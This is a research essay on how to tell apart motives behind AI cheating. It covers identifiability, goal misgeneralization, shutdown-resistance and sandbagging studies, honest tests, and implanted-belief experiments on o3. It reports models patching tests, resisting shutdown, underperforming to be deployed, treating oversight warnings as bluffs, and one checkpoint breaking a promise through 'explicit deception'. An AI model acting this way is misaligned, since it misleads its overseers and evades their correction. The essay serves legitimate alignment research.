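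The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But all three pairs in the table take only a little more code than the policy, which puts them among the simplest available. Reversing the sign of the goal and the planner together also costs little, so a sensible pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify how large each of the agent's biases is. (All this supposes a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest.)

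In their view, the missing piece is a set of "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. It seems safe to assume that a language model doesn't systematically choose what it likes least, but less safe to assume that it can drop a mannerism once it agrees that the user dislikes it.

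The theorem poses only a limited problem for the debate about cheating. The three agents in the table make the same choice in every situation, so anyone who only wants to predict them needn't decide between them. The four accounts of cheating do make different predictions in some situations, such as when the user and the grader see different tests. Researchers struggle to tell them apart mostly because they have seen only part of the policy, and they can see more of it by testing the model in new situations. The theorem matters more when developers change the planner. If a more capable successor kept its predecessor's goal but lost the planning flaw, two agents that had always behaved identically could start to behave differently.

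### The coin at the end of the level

In one video game experiment, new situations did settle which explanation of an agent's behavior was right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character runs through a level full of obstacles. The only reward came from touching a coin, which always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The trained agent reached the coin reliably. It might have been seeking the coin or just have learned to go right.

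When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a replication. But the agent touches the coin quite often by accident. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's rate is little evidence of partial success.

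Moving the coin ruled it out as the agent's goal but left other possibilities, such as reaching the wall. To test that one, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so an observer who looked only at those estimates would have named the wrong goal.

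Placing the coin randomly in as few as 2% of training levels removed much of the ambiguity, and the agent learned to pursue the coin far more reliably. But each test distinguishes only between goals that someone has thought of, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might also fit the behavior they saw.

### Why language models are harder

Even in CoinRun, one could object that the agent wanted the coin but failed to recognize it in an unusual place. This kind of objection is much more serious for language models, because a model reads what researchers tell it, may doubt it, and may guess at things they haven't mentioned.

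Suppose researchers tell the squaring agent that its reward will come from a hidden, corrected set of tests, and it still leaves in the line that returns 5. If it definitely believed them, it isn't a competent reward-seeker. But if there is a 40% chance that it didn't believe them, a reward-seeker would leave the line in 40% of the time, while an agent that wants its work to look finished would always leave it in. The observation is then only 2.5 times as likely under the second explanation as under the first.

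Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law requires a particular style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law and adopted the style, an effect the researchers call "belief transfer". Someone who saw only the change in its code could easily have concluded that it cared about EU law. Because of this effect, the researchers' early measurements could not identify whom a model was trying to please.

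### Lessons from chimpanzees

Some researchers doubt that the field should draw conclusions about motives yet. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and such moments convinced many people that apes could form sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace then systematically recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. In Nim's most famous "sentence", which was 16 signs long, he begged repeatedly for an orange. Nim may have signed more or less at random until the food came, which the paper compares to reward hacking.

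Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming: anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test meant to block bots, but a researcher had suggested using the site and did the browsing for the model. In other studies, a model receives two conflicting instructions and wavers between them, which sounds alarming when one of the instructions is about shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict on a harmless subject, such as a choice of desserts, as a control.

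Their criticism is aimed at claims of scheming, and they accept that reinforcement learning often produces models that exploit badly specified rewards. But their criticism also casts doubt on inferring a motive from cheating. Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking is quite vulnerable to this criticism because it has no control conditions. OpenAI's work on the goblins, which made a controlled comparison, holds up better.

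### A survival instinct, or unclear instructions?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 reanalysis of work by the research group Palisade, shows how much a control can change the interpretation. Palisade had found that some models sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. In Google DeepMind's version, a model works through math problems and runs a command to get each one. Partway through, the model receives a warning that the next use of the command will shut it down. If it complies, it cannot submit its answers.

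Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the command immediately in only 7% of 1,000 episodes, though even looking around first counted as a failure. When the researchers warned the model in advance that it must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. It reached 100% when they made clear that this took priority over everything else and that the model should keep running the command. Compliance stayed at 100% when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it. The model also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers.

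Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance, although a mild preference for survival might remain. Clearer wording did not eliminate the resistance in every model. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), xAI's Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after one of Palisade's clarifications, and 2% of the time after a much more emphatic one. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials and describes the models as subverting shutdown to finish the task.

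A reader of the reanalysis suggested instead that the model did see shutdown as an obstacle to its goal but cared more about explicit instructions. A confused model and a model with a strong but overridable drive to finish would both comply once the instructions were clear. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a robust survival instinct, but it can't show which of these two explanations is right.

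Deliberate underperformance has turned out similarly. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, gave DeepSeek's R1 an arithmetic test and a file that said it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. R1 scored 50% or lower in about 60% of runs, as if it were trying to be deployed. But the prompt also said that the test was meant to determine whether it could be deployed, so R1 might have thought the user wanted a low score. Two rewrites of the prompt meant to clarify this cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to the rate when R1 had a reason to do well.

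I'm less sure than they are that this shows pure confusion. One rewrite also labeled the passage about deployment as something models should ignore, which might have stopped a model from acting on a real wish to be deployed. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that changing the prompt is the most effective way its researchers found to check a motive, but that it is hard to know what effect such a change had.

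Confusion is a weaker explanation for much of the cheating under debate, since o3, for example, could tell that the user would object. Gerson and Aditya themselves call reward hacking in realistic coding tasks a promising subject, because current models do it without such contrived setups.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct reply to the skeptics is to run the missing controls. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They then varied 12 features independently and at random, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

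Six of the features should matter to an agent pursuing a goal; one is whether people will review its actions. The other six included the date and general instructions about how to behave. The two groups explained about equal shares of the changes in behavior, though a different choice of features might have given a different split. A conflict between the model's goals and those of the people around it multiplied the odds of misbehavior by roughly 1.5.

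One of the features, whether the misbehavior would achieve anything, helps distinguish pursuit from habit. A model that misbehaves to bring about a result should stop when the misbehavior would achieve nothing, for example because the message would reach its recipient anyway. But this made little difference to the models' behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences, though they note that their hints were often subtle and that they don't know whether the models believed the action would fail.

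Even a large effect can be hard to interpret. In one scenario, recent Claude models almost always sent an email as instructed unless there was a conflict of goals. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models were often asking the user for clarification, a reasonable response to a conflict. UK AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, leaves open whether conflict makes models pursue their own goals or just makes the chance to misbehave more noticeable. Experiments like these can establish what a behavior depends on, but inferring a motive also requires a theory of what the model believes.

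### Claiming less

Another reply is to make narrower claims. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, since a model might attend to its grader in coding tasks and to the user in conversation. This makes the claim testable, and one counterexample from ordinary chat no longer refutes it. But a claim about short Python tasks gives little assurance about a month-long research project, where people most want to know the motive.

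One can also use motives only to predict behavior, without claiming anything about the model's inner life, as Mallen and Shlegeris do in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. This answers part of the complaint about mentalistic language, and it makes the choice between Armstrong and Mindermann's equivalent pairs unimportant as long as the agent stays the same. But a motive then has to predict behavior better than a plainer description would.

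Langosco and colleagues show how to make this comparison exact. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals, and how probable it would be if the agent were following some fixed rule, averaged over many possible rules:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

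Here $\tau$ is the path, $R$ is a possible goal, $d$ is a possible rule, and $\eta$ is how plausible each is beforehand. In a small grid world, one agent kept walking to the place where its target used to be. The method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. Another agent had memorized a route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. The method gave a 6.7% probability that this agent was pursuing a goal.

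The sums soon become impossible to compute in larger environments, and nobody can list all the goals and habits a language model might have. Researchers can still compare the accounts more roughly by writing down what each one predicts in a new situation before they run the model.

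## Tests that would tell the accounts apart

The squaring task, in which the agent patches its code to satisfy a mistaken tenth test, is simple enough that such predictions can be worked out by hand. The table shows what each account predicts after a single change to this task, assuming the agent notices the change and believes it. An asterisk marks a prediction that researchers have published in general form. The rest are inferences from the definitions of the four accounts.

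| Change to the task | Reward-seeking | Apparent-success-seeking | Learned habit | Evaluator-approval seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader now rewards reports of a mistaken test | Reports the test* | Patches, if ten passes still look better | Patches* | Reports the test, if the grader is its judge* |
| A command raises the score but makes the tests visibly fail | Runs the command* | Leaves it alone | Ignores it | Leaves it alone, if the judge would see |
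| Hidden, correct tests set the reward, but the user's screen shows correct code failing | Submits correct code | Patches | Patches | Depends on what the judge sees |
| Everyone knows the tenth test no longer counts, but it still prints its error | Stops patching* | Stops patching | Patches* | Stops patching |
| Patching no longer works, but an exploit unlike any in training does | Looks for the new exploit* | Looks for it, if the result would seem finished | Tries old tricks* | Looks for it, if the judge wouldn't object |
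| Nobody will grade the work | Stops patching, or acts as if still in training* | Patches, if anyone will see the result | Patches | Stops patching, unless someone will read it |

The published predictions come from Højmark and colleagues, from Mallen and Shlegeris, and from nostalgebraist.

### Working through the changes

If developers tell the agent that the grader gives full marks for reporting a mistaken test, a reward-seeker should stop patching. But an honest agent would report the test too, so developers also need runs in which the grader penalizes such reports. They can then measure how much the agent's behavior differs between the two conditions. Even a large difference won't show whether the agent seeks reward or approval, because the grader both assigns the reward and judges the work.

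A command that raises the score but causes a visible failure separates the accounts. For example, it might set the score to its maximum but crash the test program, so that the user and any reviewer see ten failures. Only a reward-seeker has a reason to run it. Turner defines a reward optimizer by much the same choice. A refusal is harder to interpret, because developers may have trained the agent not to tamper with anything that looks like a score. In the closest experiment, which Turner cites, Anthropic nudged Claude toward editing its own reward function, and Claude rarely did.

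One experiment would grade the model with hidden, corrected tests, so that correct work earns reward but looks like failure to the user. A reward-seeker should do the work correctly, while a model that wants the task to look finished should patch the code to pass the visible tests. Patching wouldn't prove that the model wants the task to look finished, though, because a model that patches from habit would do the same, as would a model seeking approval from a judge who sees only the screen, or a reward-seeker that doubts the hidden tests exist.

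To isolate habit, developers need to remove every benefit of the patch and keep whatever triggers it. They could tell the agent, the user and the reviewer that the tenth test is wrong and no longer counts, but leave the program printing the same error. The patch would then no longer raise the score, impress anyone or make the work look more finished. An agent that only half believes the announcement might still patch, since it would lose nothing by doing so. Developers could mostly rule out this explanation by deducting several points for each special case, in results that everyone sees. Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar test, which left the same doubt about whether the model believed what it was told.

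In the new environment, the inputs are random, so the agent can't write a patch for them in advance, but the scoring program reads its expected answers from a file that the agent can edit. If the agent never encountered such a file in training, no narrow habit would lead it straight there. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that narrow drives do worst in this kind of situation. But a broad habit, such as changing whatever is easiest to change, might also lead the agent to the file, and a reward-seeker might lack the skill to find it. Outsiders also rarely know which exploits a model encountered in training. Experiments can avoid this last problem by training a model on known exploits and then offering it different ones.

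Telling the agent that nobody will grade its work may not separate the accounts, because reward-seekers could respond in two ways. One kind acts as if it were still in training, whatever the evidence. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, also describes a kind that gives its desire for reward less weight as it becomes more confident that training is over, so that its other motives take over. An agent that keeps patching could therefore be a reward-seeker of the first kind, an apparent-success-seeker or an agent acting on learned habits.

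Researchers can also reverse this test. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a proposal from August 2026, suggests telling the model that OpenAI researchers will closely monitor its progress. If it then misbehaves less, it probably knew that they would object. That result would help rule out misunderstanding, but it wouldn't distinguish a reward-seeker from an approval-seeker, because both would have reason to behave better when watched.

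No single change separates all four accounts, but a combination can. Suppose the agent doesn't touch the score-raising command, patches when correct code looks broken, and stops patching once everyone knows the tenth test doesn't count. Then it is probably trying either to make its work look successful or to win the approval of a judge who sees only the screen. Developers could then tell it that this judge prefers candor to a clean set of passes. An agent seeking approval should start reporting the bad test, while one that wants its work to look successful should keep patching.

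### Honest tests

Most tests for misbehavior depend on the model not understanding its situation. An honest test instead gives the model a real choice in which revealing its aim is the best way to achieve it. Joe Carlsmith discussed this idea in *Scheming AIs* (2023), arguing that if a model seeks reward on the episode, developers can offer it that reward and it will accept.

Mallen and Shlegeris described one version of an honest test in December 2025, in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful or unproductive behavior. In the squaring task, they might promise the maximum reward for a function that returns 7 whatever the input. They would also say that they will try to train away any willingness to accept. Both statements would be sincere. A reward-seeker should return 7, because the reward arrives in this episode and the retraining comes later. A model that wants to be deployed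 should write the correct function, because accepting could prevent its deployment. A schemer should decline for the same reason, which is why Carlsmith considers honest tests much less reliable for detecting schemers.

In Mallen's version from January 2026, developers offer the model more by giving it full control of its weights (the parameters that training adjusts) and its training process, inside an isolated computer system. They then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum or does something else they wouldn't want.

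Neither version was designed to separate reward-seeking from the other three accounts of cheating. An agent that wants its work to look successful should refuse to write a function that always returns 7, and so should one that wants the approval of a judge who values correct code. A model with only habits has no aim that the offer could appeal to, but it may have a strong habit of following instructions, and an offer from its developers can sound like an instruction. A helpful model might accept for the same reason. Developers could reduce this confusion by saying that they would prefer the correct function but will reward the bad one anyway.

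Accepting the offer is stronger evidence for reward-seeking than refusing it is against. Suppose a reward-seeker has a 50% chance of believing the offer, and accepts if it does and refuses otherwise, while a model that wants to be deployed accepts by mistake 5% of the time. An acceptance then multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by ten, while a refusal cuts them roughly in half.

A refusal might not mean that the model had some other aim in training. Mallen points out that a model could seek reward throughout training without ever meeting a case where getting it would lead developers to remove its reward-seeking. When it first met such a case, it might prefer to avoid notice. Training would not have settled whether it cared about reward or about surviving selection, because the same behavior had always achieved both.

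Training a model against honest tests can also spoil them, because a reward-seeker that no longer trusts the offers made in these tests will refuse them and keep seeking reward everywhere else.

No one seems to have tried the full offer, with control of weights and training. One reader of the December essay urged someone to build a test of whether models do arbitrary or misaligned things when rewarded for them. The reader guessed that two models would follow the reward much more than others: a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, and a model that Anthropic had trained to reward hack.

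Models have received smaller honest offers. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from March 2026, describes a procedure that uses real payments. A model chooses between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with, say, a 99% chance of the inexpensive thing it wants most and a neutral outcome otherwise. If the neutral outcome counts as 0 and the favorite as 1, a payment the model likes exactly as much as the gamble is worth 0.99 to it. Repeating this with different payments and tasks would show what the model values, and whether that changes between coding and conversation.

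An informal trial on Claude Opus 4.6 was inconclusive. The model had to answer a question about American history and could choose either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, or a 90% chance of something it preferred. It reluctantly chose the donation in one sample and declined to choose in the other. It generally denied having preferences of this kind. In one sample, a summary of its reasoning included the thought that it wasn't a reward-seeker who secretly wanted a number to go up, so it may have seen such a preference as something to disown. There were only two samples, and one used a badly designed choice in which the donation was at least as good as the alternative.

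*Making deals with AIs* describes another real offer, a bounty for models that report their own misalignment. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported minor faults, such as producing biased content or making things up, and the organizers paid out on six reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro also listed its desire for the bounty as a subtle form of scheming. An honest model could have filed the same reports as one that only wanted the bounty.

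### The score in the log and the score in the update

Anyone who offers a model reward must choose between the number used in the training update and the copy that people read in the training log.

Suppose 16 agents each pass nine of the ten tests and earn nine points, and one of them also changes its log entry from 9 to 100. The update still receives sixteen 9s, so under DeepSeek's formula every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the tampering. If the agent had instead changed its number before the update used it, its advantage would have been about +3.87, and the update would have strongly reinforced everything it did. (Changing the number to 10 would have worked just as well, because the formula divides by the standard deviation.)

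Developers could use this difference to find out which number a model pursues. A strict reward-seeker would overwrite the number used in the update. An agent seeking a high recorded score would edit the log and leave the number used in the update unchanged. One seeking to look successful would edit whichever number the user reads.

A model that edits the log may be a reward-seeker that mistakenly believes the training update takes the reward value from there. Developers could show the model the code first, though that might alert it to the test. Mallen also uses "reward-seeker" loosely enough to include a model that pursues the score a reward model would assign, so a model could leave the final reward value alone and still count as a reward-seeker.

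No update happens outside training, so developers have to create one to run this test honestly. Redwood Research's March essay suggests that they could do this easily by calculating an update with the promised reward and never deploying the updated model. This would satisfy a model that cares about the update itself, but not one that cares whether the updated model is deployed.

### When the model suspects a test

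The quickest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to tell it what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues did this by adding a note to short Python exercises. The note said that the grader preferred one harmless style, such as double quotes, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In other runs, they swapped the preferences. To check that the method could detect a known aim, they also instructed models to put the preferences of the grader, users or leadership above everything else. The method correctly identified whose preferences the model had been told to favor each time.

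They then tested versions of o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Both leaned toward the grader wherever the researchers placed the note, but the results didn't consistently show which version leaned more. With the note in the user's message, the grader's advantage over leadership was 50 percentage points for the early version and 48 for the late one, while its advantage over users rose from 56 to 69. With the note elsewhere, the early version showed the larger gaps. Five other prompt-based tests were no more consistent. When the researchers trained the beliefs into the models instead, the late version did lean more toward the grader. The prompt-based results may have been inconsistent partly because the late version was worse at following instructions of any kind.

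The result for GPT-5.5 was even less stable. With the note in the user's message, the model favored the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in the other. After the researchers added a one-line label that made the exercise look like a test, the gaps became −9 and −5. In some transcripts, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. In one, it reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that reasons this way is seeking the grader's approval, but its answer would count in this test as evidence that it isn't.

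In a simpler test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked the late o3 version for a random odd number while a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, and the model might have mistaken the block for part of its instructions.

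Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, doubts that an honest test could classify the late o3 version. In nearly any interaction, the model reasoned at length about the real purpose of the situation, through several layers of what the developers would want it to think they wanted. Schoen thinks this allows nearly any interpretation of what the model does next. Some people who saw its reasoning concluded that it was just a reward-seeker, and therefore less worrying than a schemer, but Schoen concluded that nobody can tell what it is.

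Another researcher replied that the model had in effect already taken an honest test. It had openly exploited a toy task that revealed how the grading worked, which would be a bad idea for a schemer or a model trying to be deployed. Schoen disagreed, noting that when the task warned that people would review its reasoning if it used the exploit, the model sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. Schoen added that a schemer might judge, perhaps correctly, that no company would do expensive retraining over a hack in a toy exercise. This second objection seems strong to me, because accepting a bad offer separates a reward-seeker from a schemer only if the model expects accepting to have bad consequences for it.

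Models have good reason to be suspicious. *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what a model sees and remembers, and regularly test models on invented scenarios. It proposes that developers decide in advance when they will be honest with models and keep to that policy. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is an attempt to write such a policy, so that models can trust a company's real offers. Mallen suggests building a reputation for honesty, or training models to believe such offers, but warns that both might fail. For many of the changes in the table, developers can at least tell the model the truth, for example by actually removing the tenth test from the score.

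The main alternative is to train a belief into the model instead of stating it in the prompt, where the model might doubt it. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 responses from models trained this way and found one in which the model wondered whether the implanted information was a red herring. However, the search could find only doubts that a model wrote down, and more capable models may be better at noticing how training has changed their beliefs.

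*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes training a model to believe that the grader rewards one action, while a different action gets a model deployed. A reward-seeker should choose the first action, and a model that wants to be deployed should choose the second. This would answer much the same question as an honest test, but researchers wouldn't have to make the model an offer.

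## What happens when a model's beliefs about its grader are changed

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research have run experiments much like this. They trained models to believe that a grader prefers one thing while somebody else prefers the opposite, then observed which preference the models followed. Most of the experiments involve harmless choices of coding style, but one tests whether a model keeps a promise.

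### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents that present a claim as established fact. As in pretraining, the model learns to predict the text. One document is a transcript of an OpenAI staff meeting in which a sales executive credits the company's rule on double quotes with winning contracts. Another is a workshop manual on a nonexistent European law that bans a compact way of building lists in Python.

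The claims cover three choices of Python style: compact lists ("comprehensions") or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They attribute preferences to four authorities, which are the automatic grader used in reinforcement learning, the people who use language models to write code, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. EU law is a control, since a model has little reason to follow it when choosing a style for a short program. The documents describe only which style each authority favors, because a model that read about AI models adopting a style might simply have imitated them.

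Documents about one authority weren't enough, because beliefs about one authority can transfer to another. This transfer made a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership follow EU law. The final method, Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning, therefore uses documents that give two authorities opposing preferences. To compare the grader with users, the researchers train one copy of a model on 4,600 documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and 4,600 in which users prefer loops. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the prompts don't mention anyone's preferences.

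The result is the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of responses that show feature $f$, such as comprehensions. $G_f$ means the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other authority prefers its opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its responses and the second in 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor.

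The researchers convert each rate into log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting, so that they can average over different tasks. The gap in the example then becomes 2.6. A change from 90% to 99% is nine points but gives a log-odds gap of 2.4, because log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%.

Suppose that a belief about the grader shifts the log-odds by $g$ toward whatever the grader prefers, and a belief about users shifts them by $u$ toward whatever users prefer. The first copy moves by $g - u$ and the second by $u - g$, so the gap is $2(g - u)$. With $g = 1.5$ and $u = 0.2$, this gives 2.6 again. The subtraction cancels anything that moves both copies equally, including a liking for comprehensions that comes just from reading so much about them, which Højmark and colleagues also wanted to rule out. But the gap measures only the difference between the two effects, so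 a gap of zero could mean that the model responds equally to its beliefs about the grader and about users, or that it responds to neither.

### Why the researchers train the beliefs in

Teaching a model the claims in training keeps them out of the prompt, where they are false and odd enough that the model might suspect a test, as happened in the researchers' prompt-based trials. The o3 versions also tended to ignore such claims unless the prompt told them to think about each authority's preferences.

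The drawback is that the researchers measure a modified copy of the model and draw conclusions about the original. They also struggled to make the beliefs affect behavior. In early trials, models could state the new facts when asked but often didn't use them while coding. Results improved after the researchers removed a marker from the start of each document and stopped mixing in ordinary text. They warn that a small gap in a new model might therefore mean that the documents didn't work rather than that the model is indifferent to its grader.

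### Models whose aims are known

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. For each one, they instructed the model to serve that authority, kept the attempts in which it did, and rewrote its reasoning to remove any trace of the instruction. They then trained the model on these edited attempts.

On short Python tasks, each version favored its own authority. The version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had also leaned that way, and the training to please users had worked least well. When asked directly whom it served, the users' version named users 82% of the time, while the grader's version named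 the grader 99% of the time. Compared with the original model, the users' version still moved toward users on all four sets of tasks. The method therefore seems better at showing how a model has changed than at identifying whom it is most inclined to please.

These three versions had also learned to write openly about pleasing their authority, which may make their aims unusually easy to detect. A harder check used two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Averaged over the three rivals, the grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward-seeking more strongly.

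The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to write more comprehensions just because a grader likes them. The larger gap therefore suggests that training had taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than editing tests.

Training had also taught the cheating gpt-oss-120b some habits. To check what the model remembered, the researchers asked it in ordinary chat which style users prefer. In 23 of 96 responses, it gave no usable answer and instead tried to consult an outside source, such as a code repository that didn't exist. This looks much like the reflexes nostalgebraist describes, and the same model also adjusts its code to suit the grader.

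### The gap during o3's training

The researchers then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, every style and both directions. Each copy did 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these put the model in an awkward situation, such as having a chance to disable a monitor, but only the style of its code counted toward the gap.

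Averaged over the 14 tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The researchers estimated the probability of each increase at 1.000, to three decimal places. The gaps among the other authorities changed comparatively little, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (probability 0.98). If training had just made o3 more responsive to any authority it had read about, the gaps among the other authorities should have grown about as much as the grader gaps.

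On short Python tasks the grader gained against every rival, with a probability of at least 0.99, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, its lead over users more likely shrank than grew. Even a probability of 1.000 overstates the certainty, because it accounts only for chance in which responses the researchers sampled. Each measurement comes from a single fine-tuning of each copy, and every checkpoint comes from the same reinforcement learning run. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 86%, so fine-tuning may not add much noise. However, the five sets of documents overlapped by more than four-fifths, and the experiments don't show whether another reinforcement learning run would have the same effect.

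A more serious worry is that the late checkpoint may simply recall the grader more often. It mentioned the implanted claims more in its reasoning, and at every checkpoint almost all of those mentions were about the grader. All the checkpoints could name the grader's preference when asked, so they differ in what they recall while writing code. The researchers repeated the comparison using only responses that correctly recalled an authority's preference. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But this restriction kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of the ten added tasks, so the comparison rests on few cases.

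They also tested some other explanations. The increase remained when they compared responses with similar amounts of reasoning. The late checkpoint found the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was similar for every authority.

One explanation hasn't been ruled out: as a model gets better at programming, it might come to associate code more strongly with graders than with users or executives. It could then recall the grader's preferences without caring about its score. The researchers suggest testing this by making the grader's preferences conflict with PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they haven't run this comparison. If a model followed the grader over PEP 8, its choice would be much harder to explain by association.

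### A promise that depends on the grader

To test behavior closer to cheating than the use of quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about agents that can't finish a task without breaking a rule. One set says the grader rewards finishing by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences.

The model then receives a coding task that it can finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the necessary access, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can keep the promise and leave the task unfinished, or break the promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

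| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's by almost 70.

In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any lie as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail unless the model finished the task. It made the promise, called its plan "explicit deception" and used the tool.

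The same copies also took a test in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one, so the effect isn't limited to one scenario. This second test isn't an independent check on the fine-tuning, because it used the same copies.

### Did the documents just make honesty more salient?

All of these documents discuss honesty at length, whichever authority they describe as wanting it, and that alone might make a model more honest. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before, even when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing. The researchers suspect that the documents reminded the model of honesty and promise-keeping. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often the original checkpoints would lie.

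If reading about honesty affected both copies equally, the effect would cancel out of the log-odds gap, and the late checkpoint's gap would still be far larger. But the effect may differ between the copies, because during a coding task a model might more easily recall a document in which a grader demands honesty than one in which an executive does. The late checkpoint reasons about graders more, so it would then show a larger gap even if it were not trying to please them. The style experiments included control pairs such as users and leadership, but the honesty experiment compared only the grader and leadership.

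Some evidence goes against this explanation. After the late checkpoint read documents saying that leadership demands honesty and the grader rewards finishing, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading anything. Text about honesty had little visible effect unless the documents said the grader favored it. The documents may have pushed the model equally toward honesty and toward finishing, so that the two effects canceled out. Researchers could check this by adding documents that praise honesty without saying who rewards it, while leaving the grader's preference unchanged.

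### How deep the beliefs go

The method also depends on the documents changing only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. They hoped it could then learn to cheat on coding tasks without becoming worse in other ways. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than a cheating model that had read no such documents. Training on the documents alone had also made it more likely to act against a planned monitoring system in a test where it could use blackmail.

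In a separate experiment, Jose and Stastny taught the model a new association between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. This association did carry over into the model's behavior after it learned to cheat. They conclude that such documents can create new associations but do not easily override old ones.

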